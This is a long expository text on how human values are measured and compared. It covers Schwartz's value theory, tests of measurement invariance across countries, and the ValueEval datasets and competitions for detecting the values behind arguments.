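The results for helping show why equal prediction is poor evidence of equivalence. Helping correlated at .17 with valuing care for close others and at .16 with valuing power over people, though these values are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. Hanel and his co-authors suggest that some people help others because it raises their status, so the same behaviour can serve either value.

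The point-sharing task illustrates the jingle fallacy. Students with a "prosocial" orientation on the task reported almost exactly as much prosocial behaviour as the others (2.70 against 2.68 on a five-point scale). The task never lets students give the stranger more than they keep, so it may measure a preference for equal shares more than a willingness to help.

### Correlations between Schwartz's and Gouveia's values

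Because the same students answered both questionnaires, Hanel and his co-authors could also correlate the two sets of values directly. Gouveia's "normative" values (obedience, religiosity and tradition) correlated at .71 with Schwartz's tradition. Given the reliabilities (alphas) they report, the highest correlation they could expect was about .77, so the two scales seem to measure nearly the same thing.

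The other matches were weaker. Gouveia's "promotion" values (power, prestige and success) correlated at .59 with power over people and .54 with achievement, which makes sense for a category that combines the two. His "existence" values (health, stability and survival) correlated at .47 with personal security.

His "interactive" values (affection, belonging and support) sound much like benevolence towards people one is close to, but they correlated slightly more with achievement (.44) than with benevolence (.42). The researchers don't seem to have centred the scores, so students who rated everything highly would have raised all these correlations. Even so, a good match for benevolence should have correlated clearly more with it than with achievement.

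Differences between the questionnaires also affected the answers. When the researchers mapped all 25 categories together in three dimensions, some of Gouveia's categories fell at one end of the third dimension and some of Schwartz's at the other, probably because the question formats differed.

### The same structure across countries

Schwartz has a separate theory about whole countries, with seven orientations instead of ten values. The orientations include hierarchy, which accepts an unequal distribution of power, and egalitarianism, which stresses concern for others. To test such a theory, researchers average each value within each country and check which averages rise and fall together across countries.

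In her thesis, *What is Right?*, Melanie Vauclair meta-analyzed studies that used Rokeach's survey, and she published the analysis with colleagues in 2011. She found that Schwartz's country-level structure held up with different samples and a different way of measuring priorities. This is stronger evidence than another study with Schwartz's own questionnaire would be, because a structure that appears with both methods is less likely to be a product of either.

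She also found a group of values that Schwartz had not included in his analysis. She named it "self-fulfilled connectedness" and describes it as the pursuit of non-material goals, which people endorse in countries where their basic needs are met. Converting Rokeach's survey into Schwartz's values would lose this group. So some of the items that researchers discard because they don't fit Schwartz's framework may measure something it leaves out.

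The meta-analysis is about countries, so it doesn't show that the two surveys give the same results for individuals. Countries where people value obedience may also be countries where people value devotion, even if the people in each country who most value obedience aren't the ones who most value devotion. Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues used Schwartz's survey to compare the structure of values across individuals and across countries in *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?* and found the two substantially similar but not identical.

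Another study in Vauclair's thesis shows that results depend on the question asked as well as the value measured. She measured the moral values of students from eight cultures both as their own values and as those of their society. The societal values differed more between cultures than the personal ones did, and she concluded that the two are different concepts. A merged list usually includes the names of values but not the questions used to measure them, so it can hide this kind of difference.

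### Which merges have support

The best-supported match is between Schwartz's "tradition" and Gouveia's normative values, because the same people answered both questionnaires and the correlation was close to the maximum possible. Decent evidence also supports treating Rokeach's "equality" as part of universalism and his "helpful", "honest" and "forgiving" as part of benevolence. However, items in the same region are not necessarily the same value. Helpfulness and honesty are both in the benevolence region, for example, but few people would confuse them, and Cheng and Fleischmann keep them separate.

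The Dutch maps give less support to their broad freedom category. "Freedom" always fell under universalism, while "independent" never did and had no clear position in six of the ten maps. Their intelligence category combines wisdom with logic, but "wisdom" always fell under self-direction, whereas "logical" fell under achievement in half the maps and had no clear position in the others. These results come from one country and from Dutch words that may not mean quite the same as the English ones, so they cast doubt on the two merged categories but don't prove them wrong.

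These studies tested most of the other merges in the 2010 list even less. Hanel and his co-authors left out the List of Values and the inventories of work values because they worried that a longer survey would tire their respondents. Merges involving work inventories, such as England's "industry leadership" with Rokeach's "capable", are therefore still judgments based on wording.

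## Comparing countries with Schwartz's questionnaires

Researchers who use one questionnaire in two countries don't have to match items from different inventories, but they still need the items to work the same way in both places. A Dane and a Spaniard may both answer "like me" to a portrait without caring equally about the value it is meant to measure. This problem could affect a lot of research. According to the European Social Survey (2023), scholars had published 4,913 English-language works based on its data by 2019, and its questionnaire has always included Schwartz's 21 portraits.

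### Measurement invariance

A simple model describes how someone answers an item:

answer = intercept + loading × value + error

The value is how much the person cares about, say, security. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they infer it from the answers to several items. The loading is how far the answer rises when the value rises by one point. The intercept is the expected answer when the value is zero, and it is high if people readily agree with the item whatever they value. Error covers everything else that affects one person's answer and mostly cancels out in a large sample.

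A questionnaire has measurement invariance if its items relate in the same way to the value they measure in every country. People who hold that value equally strongly should then give the same answers on average, wherever they live.

Suppose that people in countries A and B care equally about security, with an average of 3 on the underlying scale, and that both security items have a loading of 1. One item describes someone who wants to live in secure surroundings, and the other describes someone who wants a strong state. In country B, almost everyone agrees with wanting a strong state, so that item has a higher intercept there.

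| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Secure surroundings | 1 + 1 × 3 = 4 | 1 + 1 × 3 = 4 |
| Strong state | 1 + 1 × 3 = 4 | 1.8 + 1 × 3 = 4.8 |
| Average security score | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Country B scores 0.4 points higher even though its people care no more about security.

A careful researcher would notice that the countries differ on only one of the two items, but couldn't tell from these alone which item is misleading. People in country B might really care more about security but be reluctant to agree with the item about secure surroundings. A third item would help to settle this.

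If both intercepts were 0.4 points higher in country B, the items would be consistent with each other and a test of invariance would not detect the shift. Such tests can therefore miss a national habit of rating everything highly, which is the problem centred scores address.

Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance:

| Level | What has to be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
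|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which value | Whether the same values can be told apart |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How values relate to other things, such as age or voting |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

Metric invariance without scalar invariance is like having two bathroom scales, one of which always reads two kilos too high. Two people using different scales can compare how much weight they have gained, but not how much they weigh.

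To test the levels, researchers first fit the model to all the countries at once. They then force the loadings to be equal across countries, then the intercepts, and check how much worse the model fits each time. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit and should usually be at least .90. Many researchers also accept partial invariance, which requires only two items per value to have equal loadings and intercepts.

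### The 21 portraits in Europe

Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing values back in*, ran these tests on the first round of the European Social Survey, with 39,596 people in 20 countries. They first tested each country separately and could not distinguish all ten values in any of them. They could distinguish eight values in eight countries, including Denmark and Spain, but only five in Greece, Hungary and Slovenia. Of the 61 pairs of values they had to merge, 59 were neighbours on the circle, which limits the damage to Schwartz's theory. Both exceptions came from Hungary.

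For all 20 countries together, they merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, which left seven values. In *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values*, Knoppen and Saris (2009) attribute such mergers to Schwartz's choice of items. He picked items to cover the whole breadth of each value, so some have more in common with a neighbouring value than with their own. For example, wanting to be rich counts as power, but it could just as well be something a person wants to achieve.

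The seven values passed the configural test (CFI .914) and the metric test (.905) but clearly failed the scalar test (.816). The basic model had a CFI of only .879, and it passed the configural test only after Davidov and colleagues let four items count towards more than one value.

Their other main fit measure, the RMSEA, is not adjusted for the number of countries, so even the scalar model's fit looks excellent, at .016. The usual correction multiplies the RMSEA by the square root of the number of countries, which gives about .054 for the metric model and .072 for the scalar one. Only the metric model meets the .06 limit that Steinmetz and colleagues used for the circle, which is consistent with the result from the first measure.

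Researchers can therefore use the 21 portraits to ask whether people who value security are warier of immigration in Poland than in Portugal, but should not use them to rank all 20 countries by how much their people value security.

Smaller comparisons are sometimes possible. For Denmark and Spain, Davidov and colleagues let five items have different intercepts and found that the rest were similar enough. They could then compare all seven values on the six-point scale:

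| Value | Difference in points | Country where people value it more |
|---|---|---|
| Security | .91 | Spain |
| Power and achievement | .42 | Spain |
| Hedonism | .40 | Denmark |
| Universalism and benevolence | .12 | Spain |
| Self-direction | .11 | Denmark |
| Conformity and tradition | .10 | Spain |
| Stimulation | not significant | |

The large gap in security is hard to dismiss. The gaps of around a tenth of a point are less trustworthy because they depend on which five items' parameters the researchers allowed to differ between countries. They could also easily arise if people in one country tend to give higher ratings overall.

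Partial invariance between pairs of countries also isn't enough to rank all the countries together, because the items with equal intercepts differ from pair to pair. Davidov and colleagues could compare Danes with both Spaniards and Belgians on all seven values, but Belgians with Spaniards on only five.

Comparisons over time within a country are more reliable than comparisons between countries. Davidov (2008), in *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements*, again found that averages in the survey's second round were comparable only within smaller sets of countries. But scalar invariance held between the first two rounds within each of 19 countries. A rise in Spain's security score between those rounds would therefore be easier to interpret than a gap between Spain and its neighbours.

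### More items and a looser test

Longer questionnaires more often reach scalar invariance, partly because researchers are more likely to find two items per value with equal intercepts. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) cites a comparison of Poland and Germany in which the 40-item version reached scalar invariance for every value except stimulation.

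They then looked at the 57-item version, using answers from 3,011 people in Finland, Germany, Israel, Italy, New Zealand, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. An earlier test on the same data had required loadings and intercepts to be exactly equal. All 19 values reached metric invariance in most or all of the countries. Cieciuch and colleagues say that ten also reached scalar invariance, but their own table gives a more complicated picture:

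- Five values reached full or partial scalar invariance in all eight countries: both kinds of self-direction, stimulation, societal security and caring for people close to one.
- Seven reached it in six or seven countries: hedonism, both kinds of power, personal security and the three parts of universalism.
- Seven did not reach it in any country: achievement, face, tradition, both kinds of conformity, humility and dependability.

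One entry in the table must be wrong, because it gives self-direction in action scalar invariance everywhere but no metric invariance in Italy.

People who compare cultures often want to know how much each one values tradition, obedience to rules or saving face, but these are among the values that failed the strict test of whether averages can be compared.

Small differences in intercepts may do little harm, so Cieciuch and colleagues repeated the test with a Bayesian method that lets loadings and intercepts vary slightly between countries instead of requiring them to be equal. They assumed that these differences would average zero with a variance of .01, so about 95% should be smaller than 0.2 points. Sixteen values passed, but stimulation, achievement and humility passed only after the researchers doubled the permitted variance to .02.

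Approximate invariance for all 19 values is encouraging, but the researchers loosened the standard for three values after those three failed, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much variance is too much. Stimulation failed the approximate test even though it had passed the exact one in every country, which can happen because the two methods judge fit by different criteria. A gap of half a point between two countries probably reflects a real difference, while a gap of a tenth of a point may not.

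The samples also limit what can be compared. They were convenience samples with an average age of 19.5 in New Zealand and 42.3 in Finland, so even with a perfectly invariant questionnaire, the comparison would have been between young New Zealanders and middle-aged Finns.

The largest test, *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021), analysed the answers of 53,472 people to the final 57-item version in 32 languages. Almost all the values reached configural and metric invariance. Across the groups as a whole, the 19 values also appeared on the circle in exactly the predicted order, although Schwartz had by then revised the prediction to put benevolence next to self-direction, where it had fallen in his 2012 samples.

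Schwartz and Cieciuch did not expect to find scalar invariance across so many groups, and they warn that comparisons of averages can be biased without it. They say metric invariance is enough for comparing value hierarchies, the order in which people in each group rank the values. But it seems insufficient for that too, because a high intercept that raises a country's average for security can also raise security's place in that country's ranking.

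Other questionnaires have this problem too. Sheppard and colleagues found no personality or value questionnaire with full scalar invariance across cultures. They report partial invariance for Schwartz's 21-portrait questionnaire, a better result than for most others.

### What people in most countries put first

The broad order of values can be informative even if small gaps between countries are unreliable. In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) looked for similarities between countries. They used representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, and checked the results against teachers in 56 nations and students in 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism were usually the most important values. Power, tradition and stimulation were the least important, with security, conformity, achievement and hedonism in between. In 83% of the samples,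 the ratings correlated at .80 or more with this common order.

This is strong agreement, but a correlation of .80 still allows real differences. If it is a correlation between ranks, a country could rank benevolence sixth instead of first, keep the other values in the same order, and still have a correlation above .80.

Schwartz and Bardi explain the common order by what societies need. People have to cooperate with those close to them, so every society encourages benevolence, while the pursuit of power can harm others and damage relationships. The order could also arise because people everywhere know which answers sound good. In the European data, the average rating for being loyal to friends was "like me", while the average for wanting to be rich and own expensive things was between "a little like me" and "not like me". Presumably some people who would like to be rich hesitate to say so.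 Both explanations can be true, since the answers that sound good in a country are a sign of what people there approve of.

In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the final 57-item version to 9,590 people in China aged 11 to 60. The two kinds of power ranked last, as in most countries, but the top of the ranking differed, with societal security first and caring for people close to oneself second. The researchers attribute the high rank of societal security to patriotism, a cultural emphasis on social order, and the state's response to the COVID-19 pandemic.

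This may be right, but they studied only China, so they could not test whether the items work the same way there as elsewhere. More than half of the participants whose age and gender are known were under 18, and teachers gave the questionnaire to secondary school pupils in class, which may have encouraged patriotic answers. An earlier Chinese study that they cite ranked following rules first and societal security fourth, but following rules came fourteenth in their own sample. The earlier study used an older version of the questionnaire and sampled different kinds of people, but such a large difference is a good reason not to treat either ranking as representative of China.

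Wang and colleagues also show that scalar invariance can fail within a country. The four higher-order groups of values reached scalar invariance between men and women but only metric invariance between age groups. Researchers can therefore compare the averages of Chinese men and women, but comparing the averages of teenagers and their parents is as risky as comparing those of two countries.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

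*Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) compared how much people's scores differ between countries and within them. It used answers to the Schwartz Value Survey from 67 countries, to the portraits from 19 European countries, and to the World Values Survey from 62 countries. For most values, the differences between country averages were small compared with the differences among people in the same country. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that people in different countries agree more than they disagree about what matters, and that the results refute strong claims that culture determines values. Conformity was the main exception, because it varied more between countries and people within each country agreed about it more.

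Answers to the security items have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points across the whole survey. If answers within each country are spread about that widely, the gap of .91 between Denmark and Spain accounts for roughly 13% of the variation in a group with equal numbers of Danes and Spaniards. If one person were picked at random from each country, the Spaniard would care more about security about 70% of the time. The hedonism gap accounts for only about 2% of the variation, and the Dane would care more about hedonism in about 58% of pairs. The security gap is the largest of the seven, and the two countries are at opposite ends of Europe.

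Nationality is therefore a poor predictor of a person's values. However, the calculation somewhat overstates how much people in one country differ, because random error in their answers counts as variation within the country. If half of the variation within countries were error, a between-country share of 10% would rise to about 18% once the error was removed. Small differences in averages can also matter a great deal for a country, for example when a shift of a few points decides an election.

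### Why people and countries need separate analysis

A pattern among countries can be the opposite of the pattern among people within each country. Suppose that countries P and Q have two people each. In country P, one person rates authority 5 and humility 3, and the other rates authority 3 and humility 5. In country Q, one person rates authority 3 and humility 1, and the other rates authority 1 and humility 3. In both countries, the person who cares more about authority cares less about humility. But both values average 4 in country P and 2 in country Q, so the country with the higher average for authority also has the higher average for humility.

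Schwartz reports a pattern like this in real data. Authority and humility belong to different parts of the circle when he compares individuals, but both belong to the orientation he calls hierarchy when he compares countries, since a society with accepted ranks needs some people to command and others to defer. This is why he has a separate theory for countries. *Integrating Turkish Work and Achievement Goals With Schwartz's Human Values* (Tevrüz, Turgut and Çinko, 2015) makes the related point that someone can value self-direction while living in a culture that emphasises obedience.

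Hofstede's dimensions work only at the level of countries. He used more than 100,000 questionnaires that employees of IBM had filled in between 1967 and 1973, averaged the answers by country, and looked for averages that rose and fell together. This gave him four dimensions:

- Power distance is how far people accept that power is unequal.
- Individualism, as opposed to collectivism, is how far people look after themselves instead of relying on a group.
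- Uncertainty avoidance is how threatening people find ambiguous situations.
- Masculinity, as opposed to femininity, is how far a society puts achievement and competition ahead of care and quality of life.

Hofstede later added long-term orientation and indulgence. He compared employees of one company, IBM, so their working conditions were fairly similar, but they were hardly typical of their countries. His dimensions also can't describe a person. The questions about power distance include how often employees are afraid to disagree with their managers and what kind of manager they would prefer. Country averages for these questions correlate, but individuals' answers don't, so they can't be combined into a power distance score for one person.

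Researchers have run the World Values Survey on samples of the general population every few years since 1981. Inglehart's two dimensions for comparing countries come from its questions on subjects such as the importance of God, national pride, trust in other people, and whether abortion or homosexuality is ever justified. One of the questions for self-expression is whether people have signed a petition, which depends partly on whether their country allows it. The two dimensions are useful for describing how societies differ, but they mix values with attitudes, beliefs and behaviour, so a country's position on them reflects not only what its people hold important. Since 2005, the survey has also included a short set of Schwartz's portraits.

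### Whether a failed test matters

In *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* (2021), Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, who use the World Values Survey, objected to the whole practice of testing for invariance. Their main argument is that when a country's average is close to the end of a rating scale, most answers bunch up there and items can no longer correlate strongly. For example, if 95% of people say yes to one question and 50% say yes to another, the correlation between the two can't be higher than .23, even if everyone understands both questions perfectly. A country may therefore fail a test of invariance just because its people are very liberal.

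Welzel and colleagues also argue that the items in an index of values don't need to correlate. For example, a researcher can measure social class by adding up income and education without assuming that one underlying quantity causes both. They found that their index of "emancipative values", which covers support for personal freedom and equal opportunity, was related to other characteristics of countries much as their theory predicted, despite failing the usual tests. They conclude that such failures have few practical consequences.

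Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that statistical models designed for ordered answer categories can handle answers that bunch at the end of a scale. They also object that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason for treating values as a sum of separate parts, and that this approach removes the main way of checking whether the items measure what they should. An expected correlation cannot rule out bias either. If people in democracies are more willing to voice liberal opinions to an interviewer, an index of those opinions will correlate with democracy even if people in other countries hold the same values.

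Meuleman and colleagues have the better argument about comparing averages. Welzel and colleagues are right that a failed test doesn't prove that people understood the questions differently, but a researcher who can't tell whether a difference in averages comes from values or from something else shouldn't report it as a difference in values. The argument about bunching also seems less relevant to Schwartz's portraits than to Inglehart's questions. Bunching mainly weakens the correlations between items, which should show up in the loadings, but in Europe the portraits passed the test of loadings and failed the test of intercepts.

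### Values from local lists

All these tests use Schwartz's own items, so they can't reveal a value he left out. To find one, researchers need to start from what people in a particular culture say matters to them.

The best-known attempt is the Chinese Value Survey of 1987. The psychologist Michael Bond and an international group of colleagues, who published as the Chinese Culture Connection, asked Chinese social scientists to name fundamental Chinese values and gave the resulting list of 40 to students in 22 countries. In the country averages they found four dimensions, three of which were related to Hofstede's. The fourth, "Confucian work dynamism", had no counterpart in his data. It contrasted values such as thrift, persistence and a sense of shame with others such as respect for tradition and protecting one's "face", and it was strongly related to economic growth. Hofstede added it to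 his own dimensions as long-term orientation.

Using a list made in China, researchers had therefore found a difference between countries that Hofstede's questions had missed. It is less clear whether the list also revealed values outside Schwartz's circle. Schwartz's survey includes respect for tradition and preserving one's public image, but neither thrift nor persistence. The four dimensions describe countries, so they don't show where thrift would fall among individuals' values. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people about thrift and about Schwartz's items.

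Tevrüz and colleagues did this kind of test in Turkey. They first asked students, parents and workers why people work and what it means to be successful. They condensed the answers into 23 short portraits, added ten of Schwartz's (one for each of his values), and gave all 33 to 593 students in Istanbul.

Schwartz's ten portraits appeared on the map in the order he predicts, and most of the Turkish ones fell in sensible places among them. Gaining status was near power, for instance, and avoiding missteps was near conformity. This supports the circle, although the method can't fail completely, because the program places every item somewhere on the map. The researchers also used some judgement in assigning items to regions. Integrity was slightly closer to conformity, but they assigned it to benevolence because its description seemed to fit better there.

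One group of Turkish portraits formed its own region next to self-direction. Tevrüz and colleagues called it "intellectualism", and it covered creativity, knowledge, using one's abilities, enthusiasm and a meaningful life. This region is probably less new than it appears. The study's only self-direction portrait was about making one's own decisions, and Schwartz's list of 19 values has a separate category for independence of thought, which would include creativity, knowledge and ability. That category would not cover enthusiasm or meaning, but the portrait about meaning mentions spiritual satisfaction, which suggests the spirituality category that Schwartz dropped.

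Four portraits about family life also sat close together within conservation. Schwartz divides family concerns among several values, placing family security under security and honouring parents under conformity, for example. A Turkish researcher not working from Schwartz's list might reasonably have made family a separate value.

A more serious problem for the theory is that openness to change and conservation, which should oppose each other, correlated positively (.23). Tevrüz and colleagues suggest that Turkish students see no conflict between being progressive and preserving what they have. But they report averages of raw ratings and don't mention centring the scores. People who rate everything high would push all the correlations up, and five of the six correlations among the four higher-order groups were positive. Centred scores might well have shown the usual opposition.

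The Chinese study by Wang and colleagues used only Schwartz's portraits, yet some items still fell in unexpected places on the map. The four higher-order groups were in the predicted order, but dependability, which should sit beside caring for others, lay between conservation and self-enhancement. Wang and colleagues suggest that in China being trustworthy is both a duty and a condition of success. Personal and societal security were closer to universalism than predicted, perhaps because people see their own safety as part of everyone's. The evidence for dependability is fairly weak because its three items have low internal consistency (alpha .55), but they report that Schwartz and Cieciuch's map places it in the same position.

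Local lists therefore contain few values that clearly fall outside the circle. They more often suggest that people in different countries draw the boundaries between values differently, or express a value in ways that Schwartz's items don't cover. His portrait for achievement in the Turkish study describes someone who wants others to admire their abilities. According to Tevrüz and colleagues, Turks feel successful when they make their family and others close to them proud. A Turkish student could care a lot about this kind of success and still answer that the person in the portrait is not like her.

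## A combined list of values for classifying arguments

Tevrüz and colleagues looked for values missing from Schwartz's list by asking people in Turkey what mattered to them, while Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, looked for them in other researchers' lists. Kiesel's team wanted to train programs to recognise the values an argument appeals to, even when it doesn't name them. One of their examples is the argument that anyone who commits a crime should be prosecuted, even if they felt forced to commit it. This argument doesn't mention safety or proper behaviour, but it will only persuade people who care about such things.

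### Schwartz's list with nine additions

Kiesel and colleagues considered Cheng and Fleischmann's 16 values but set them aside as coarser than Schwartz's. They started instead from Schwartz's refined theory of 19 values and compared it with Rokeach's survey, the Life Values Inventory and the World Values Survey, checking the lists against a sample of arguments. They then added nine values:

- Privacy went under self-direction of action.
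- Being intellectual and being courageous went under achievement.
- A comfortable life went under personal security.
- Behaving properly went under conformity to rules.
- Securing one's own family and being loving went under the caring part of benevolence.
- Being logical and having an objective view formed a new category, "universalism: objectivity".

The result is a list of 54 values in 20 categories, of which 19 are Schwartz's.

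Cheng and Fleischmann counted sources and dropped any value that fewer than five inventories contained, whereas Kiesel and colleagues kept what was in Schwartz's list and used the other three only to add to it. Seven of the 54 values, including curiosity and daring, appear in none of the other three lists. Keeping just the values found in all four lists would have left only equality. The new list also includes health, pleasure, obedience and respect for tradition, all of which Cheng and Fleischmann had dropped in 2010.

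The list's drawback is that it depends on Schwartz's categories being suitable and on someone's judgement of what they already cover. Annotators suggested 48 further values, such as "be fair" and "be modern", and Kiesel and colleagues decided that existing values covered most of them. They may well be right, but they give no rule for deciding when a value is already covered.

Some placements are debatable too. Schwartz counts family security as security, but the new list adds it under benevolence, which moves it from conservation to self-transcendence. Two researchers could therefore agree that a speaker cares about family and still put the speaker on different sides of the circle.

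Objectivity is the boldest addition. Kiesel and colleagues place it between tolerance and self-direction of thought based on where its meaning seems to fit, rather than on correlations between people's ratings. The Dutch maps of Rokeach's items give this placement little support, since "logical" fell most often under achievement. It is also unclear whether objectivity is a value behind an argument or just a feature of arguing, because nearly everyone who argues wants to appear logical.

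### Why one argument has several values

The annotators read arguments that each consisted of a conclusion, a stance for or against it, and a reason. For each of the 54 values, they judged whether someone making the argument, if asked "Why is that good?", might reply, "Because it is good to [value]."

One argument supports the conclusion that South Africa's COVID-19 lockdown was too strict. The reason given is that its economic effects were huge and hit the most vulnerable people hardest. It received three values:

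- *Have a comfortable life*, presumably because people lost income.
- *Have a stable society*, presumably because the damage affected the whole economy.
- *Have equality*, presumably because the burden fell unevenly.

All three are reasonable. The argument is good partly because someone who cares only about equality could accept it, and so could someone who cares only about prosperity. Kiesel and colleagues also point out that the values affect one another, because when combined with equality, a comfortable life becomes something to want for others as well as oneself.

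The labels don't show which of the three values matters most to the writer. Kiesel and colleagues suggest ranking them as a later step. Until someone does, the data record only which values people appeal to, not their value priorities.

Three crowdworkers annotated each argument, and a program combined their answers, giving more weight to annotators it estimated to be reliable. Their agreement averaged .49 on Krippendorff's alpha (unrelated to Cronbach's alpha), which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but works for any number of annotators. This is near the bottom of the range that Cheng's two coders reached with six values. Kiesel and colleagues attribute the low agreement mainly to the difficulty of keeping 54 values in mind at once.

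### The arguments

Kiesel and colleagues divided the 5,270 arguments in the first dataset into parts for Africa, China, India and the United States. The American part contained 95% of them, which is partly why Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues enlarged the dataset to 9,324 arguments in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023).

| Source | 2022 | 2023 | Origin of the arguments |
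|---|---|---|---|
| IBM collection | 5,020 | 7,368 | Crowdworkers writing on set topics (the American part) |
| Conference on the Future of Europe | | 1,098 | Comments on an EU consultation website |
| Group Discussion Ideas | 100 | 399 | An Indian website that helps people prepare for debates |
| Zhihu | 100 | 100 | A Chinese question-and-answer website |
| African Arguments | 50 | | Editorials on a pan-African news website |
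| Nahj al-Balagha | | 279 | A medieval collection of Islamic sermons, letters and sayings |
| *The New York Times* | | 80 | Twelve editorials about the pandemic |

Kiesel and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that was already fairly old, on the American part. They scored it with F1, calculated for each value and then averaged, so a rare value counts as much as a common one. BERT scored .25 on the 54 values, while assigning every value to every argument scored .16. On the 20 categories the scores were .34 and .28, a gap that could be due to chance. BERT did very well on good health (.81), probably because people who argue about health use a recognisable set of words.

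### The ValueEval competitions

In the 2023 ValueEval competition, teams built programs to assign the 20 categories to arguments. The organisers kept the correct labels for the test arguments secret, and put all arguments with the same conclusion in the same part of the data so that programs couldn't just memorise topics. The best team scored .56, compared with .42 for BERT. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset* (2024), a later version of the dataset paper, reports that a single fine-tuned language model, Llama-2-7B, did about as well as the previous best, a combination of models.

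The 2024 competition was much harder. Its dataset, described in *Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024), has 74,231 sentences from 2,648 news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. More than 70 researchers who study values annotated the texts, and their agreement was only slightly higher than the crowdworkers' (.55). The organisers also went back to Schwartz's own 19 values, dropping objectivity as a value after one competition.

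The best team scored .39, BERT .24 and random guessing .06. The scores for individual values varied enormously:

| Value | Share of sentences | Best team's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism: nature | 2.1% | .63 |
| Conformity: rules | 6.1% | .51 |
| Security: societal | 8.6% | .49 |
| Tradition | 1.3% | .46 |
| Hedonism | 0.8% | .37 |
| Self-direction: action | 3.5% | .27 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 1.3% | .24 |
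| Self-direction: thought | 1.2% | .15 |
| Humility | 0.2% | .00 |

The organisers attribute the poor results for rare values to a lack of training data. This is surely right for humility, which had only about 150 sentences for training and testing. One team ignored humility, and the highest score for it, .15, came from a team that gave GPT-4o descriptions of the values without training it on any examples. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because programs recognised nature and tradition much better than self-direction of action, which is more common than either. People who write about nature tend to mention pollution or forests, while a sentence about making one's own decisions can be about almost anything.

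A second task was to decide whether each value was "attained" or "constrained". The best teams scored .83, against .52 for guessing. These labels only partly solve the problem in Cheng's coding, where attacks on a value counted the same as support for it. According to Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024*, the competition's website, security is constrained when a sentence describes something that makes people less safe. A politician's complaint that the government has made the streets dangerous would therefore be labeled "constrained", even though she cares about security.

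Without retraining, the winning program from 2023 scored .20 on the 2024 texts, lower than the BERT model trained on those texts. The organisers conclude that such programs are not yet robust across kinds of text.

These scores are a couple of years old, and newer language models may do considerably better. *MoVa* (2025) describes a prompting method, developed for a different theory of morality, that beat the 2022 BERT model on the American arguments even though BERT had trained on arguments of that kind. The evidence is less clear for the 2024 data. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) reports a score of .315 on English data after adjusting the confidence threshold for assigning a value. That is below the 2024 winner's .39, but the winner worked with all nine languages, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Better models also can't remove the uncertainty in the labels. When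 trained annotators often disagree about a sentence, a program's answer that matches the official label reflects one defensible reading of it.

### From a set of arguments to a population

In the regional figures from 2022, a stable society comes up in 42% of the African arguments and 23% of the American ones. Freedom of thought comes up in 12% of the American arguments and none of the 100 Chinese ones. These differences may not reflect how collectivist each region is.

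Kiesel and colleagues say that no part of the data represents a culture. The 100 Chinese arguments, for example, concern only 12 conclusions. Several mention the "996" system of working from nine to nine, six days a week, so it's unsurprising that a comfortable life is a common value among them (26%). Zhihu is also subject to censorship, so an absence of appeals to freedom of thought there is weak evidence of how many Chinese people care about it.

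Differences between sources in one country can be as large as differences between countries. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues found broad-mindedness in 9.4% of the arguments in the American IBM collection but in only 1.2% of those from *The New York Times*, or one argument out of 80. The Chinese site Zhihu had a similar figure, 1.0%. The newspaper's editorials were about an epidemic, and people rarely defend a vaccination policy by appealing to broad-mindedness.

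In several of the sources, the arguments may not express their writers' own values. The crowdworkers behind the IBM collection each had to write one argument for and one against a topic, so at least one of the two probably didn't reflect their own view. Group Discussion Ideas lists 16 authors, who supply points for both sides so that readers can prepare for a debate. For the Nahj al-Balagha, the researchers reworded a few of the reasons so that they opposed the conclusion, because they wanted a better balance of stances. These are sensible ways to collect material for training a program, but they would be a poor way to survey people's values.

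All the annotators in 2022 were in the United States, and they read the Chinese arguments in translation. Kiesel and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators may have misread values in texts from other cultures. This also limits what the regional samples show about the programs, because the "correct" answers in every part came from these annotators. Measured against those answers, BERT, trained on American arguments, performed roughly as well on arguments from elsewhere, scoring .20 on the African part, .21 on the Chinese and .30 on the Indian, compared with .25 on the American test arguments.

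Using local annotators creates a different problem, which is visible in the 2024 data. Annotators marked societal security in 17.0% of the Hebrew sentences and 6.5% of the French ones. But the Hebrew annotators found some value in 86% of sentences, while the French annotators found one in only 30%. Among sentences with any value, the share with societal security is almost the same, at 20% in Hebrew and 21% in French. Because each language had its own team, we can't tell from these figures whether the Hebrew texts contained more values or the Hebrew team marked them more readily. Generous raters cause a similar problem in Schwartz's surveys, and dividing by the number of sentences with a value serves a similar purpose to centring.

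A program that labels the texts can create a difference that isn't in them. Suppose that 10% of sentences in both newspapers and manifestos appeal to tradition, but the program finds 60% of those in newspapers and 30% of those in manifestos. It will report 6% and 3%, and journalists will seem to appeal to tradition twice as often as politicians. This is a realistic worry, because the 2023 winner performed poorly on the 2024 texts.

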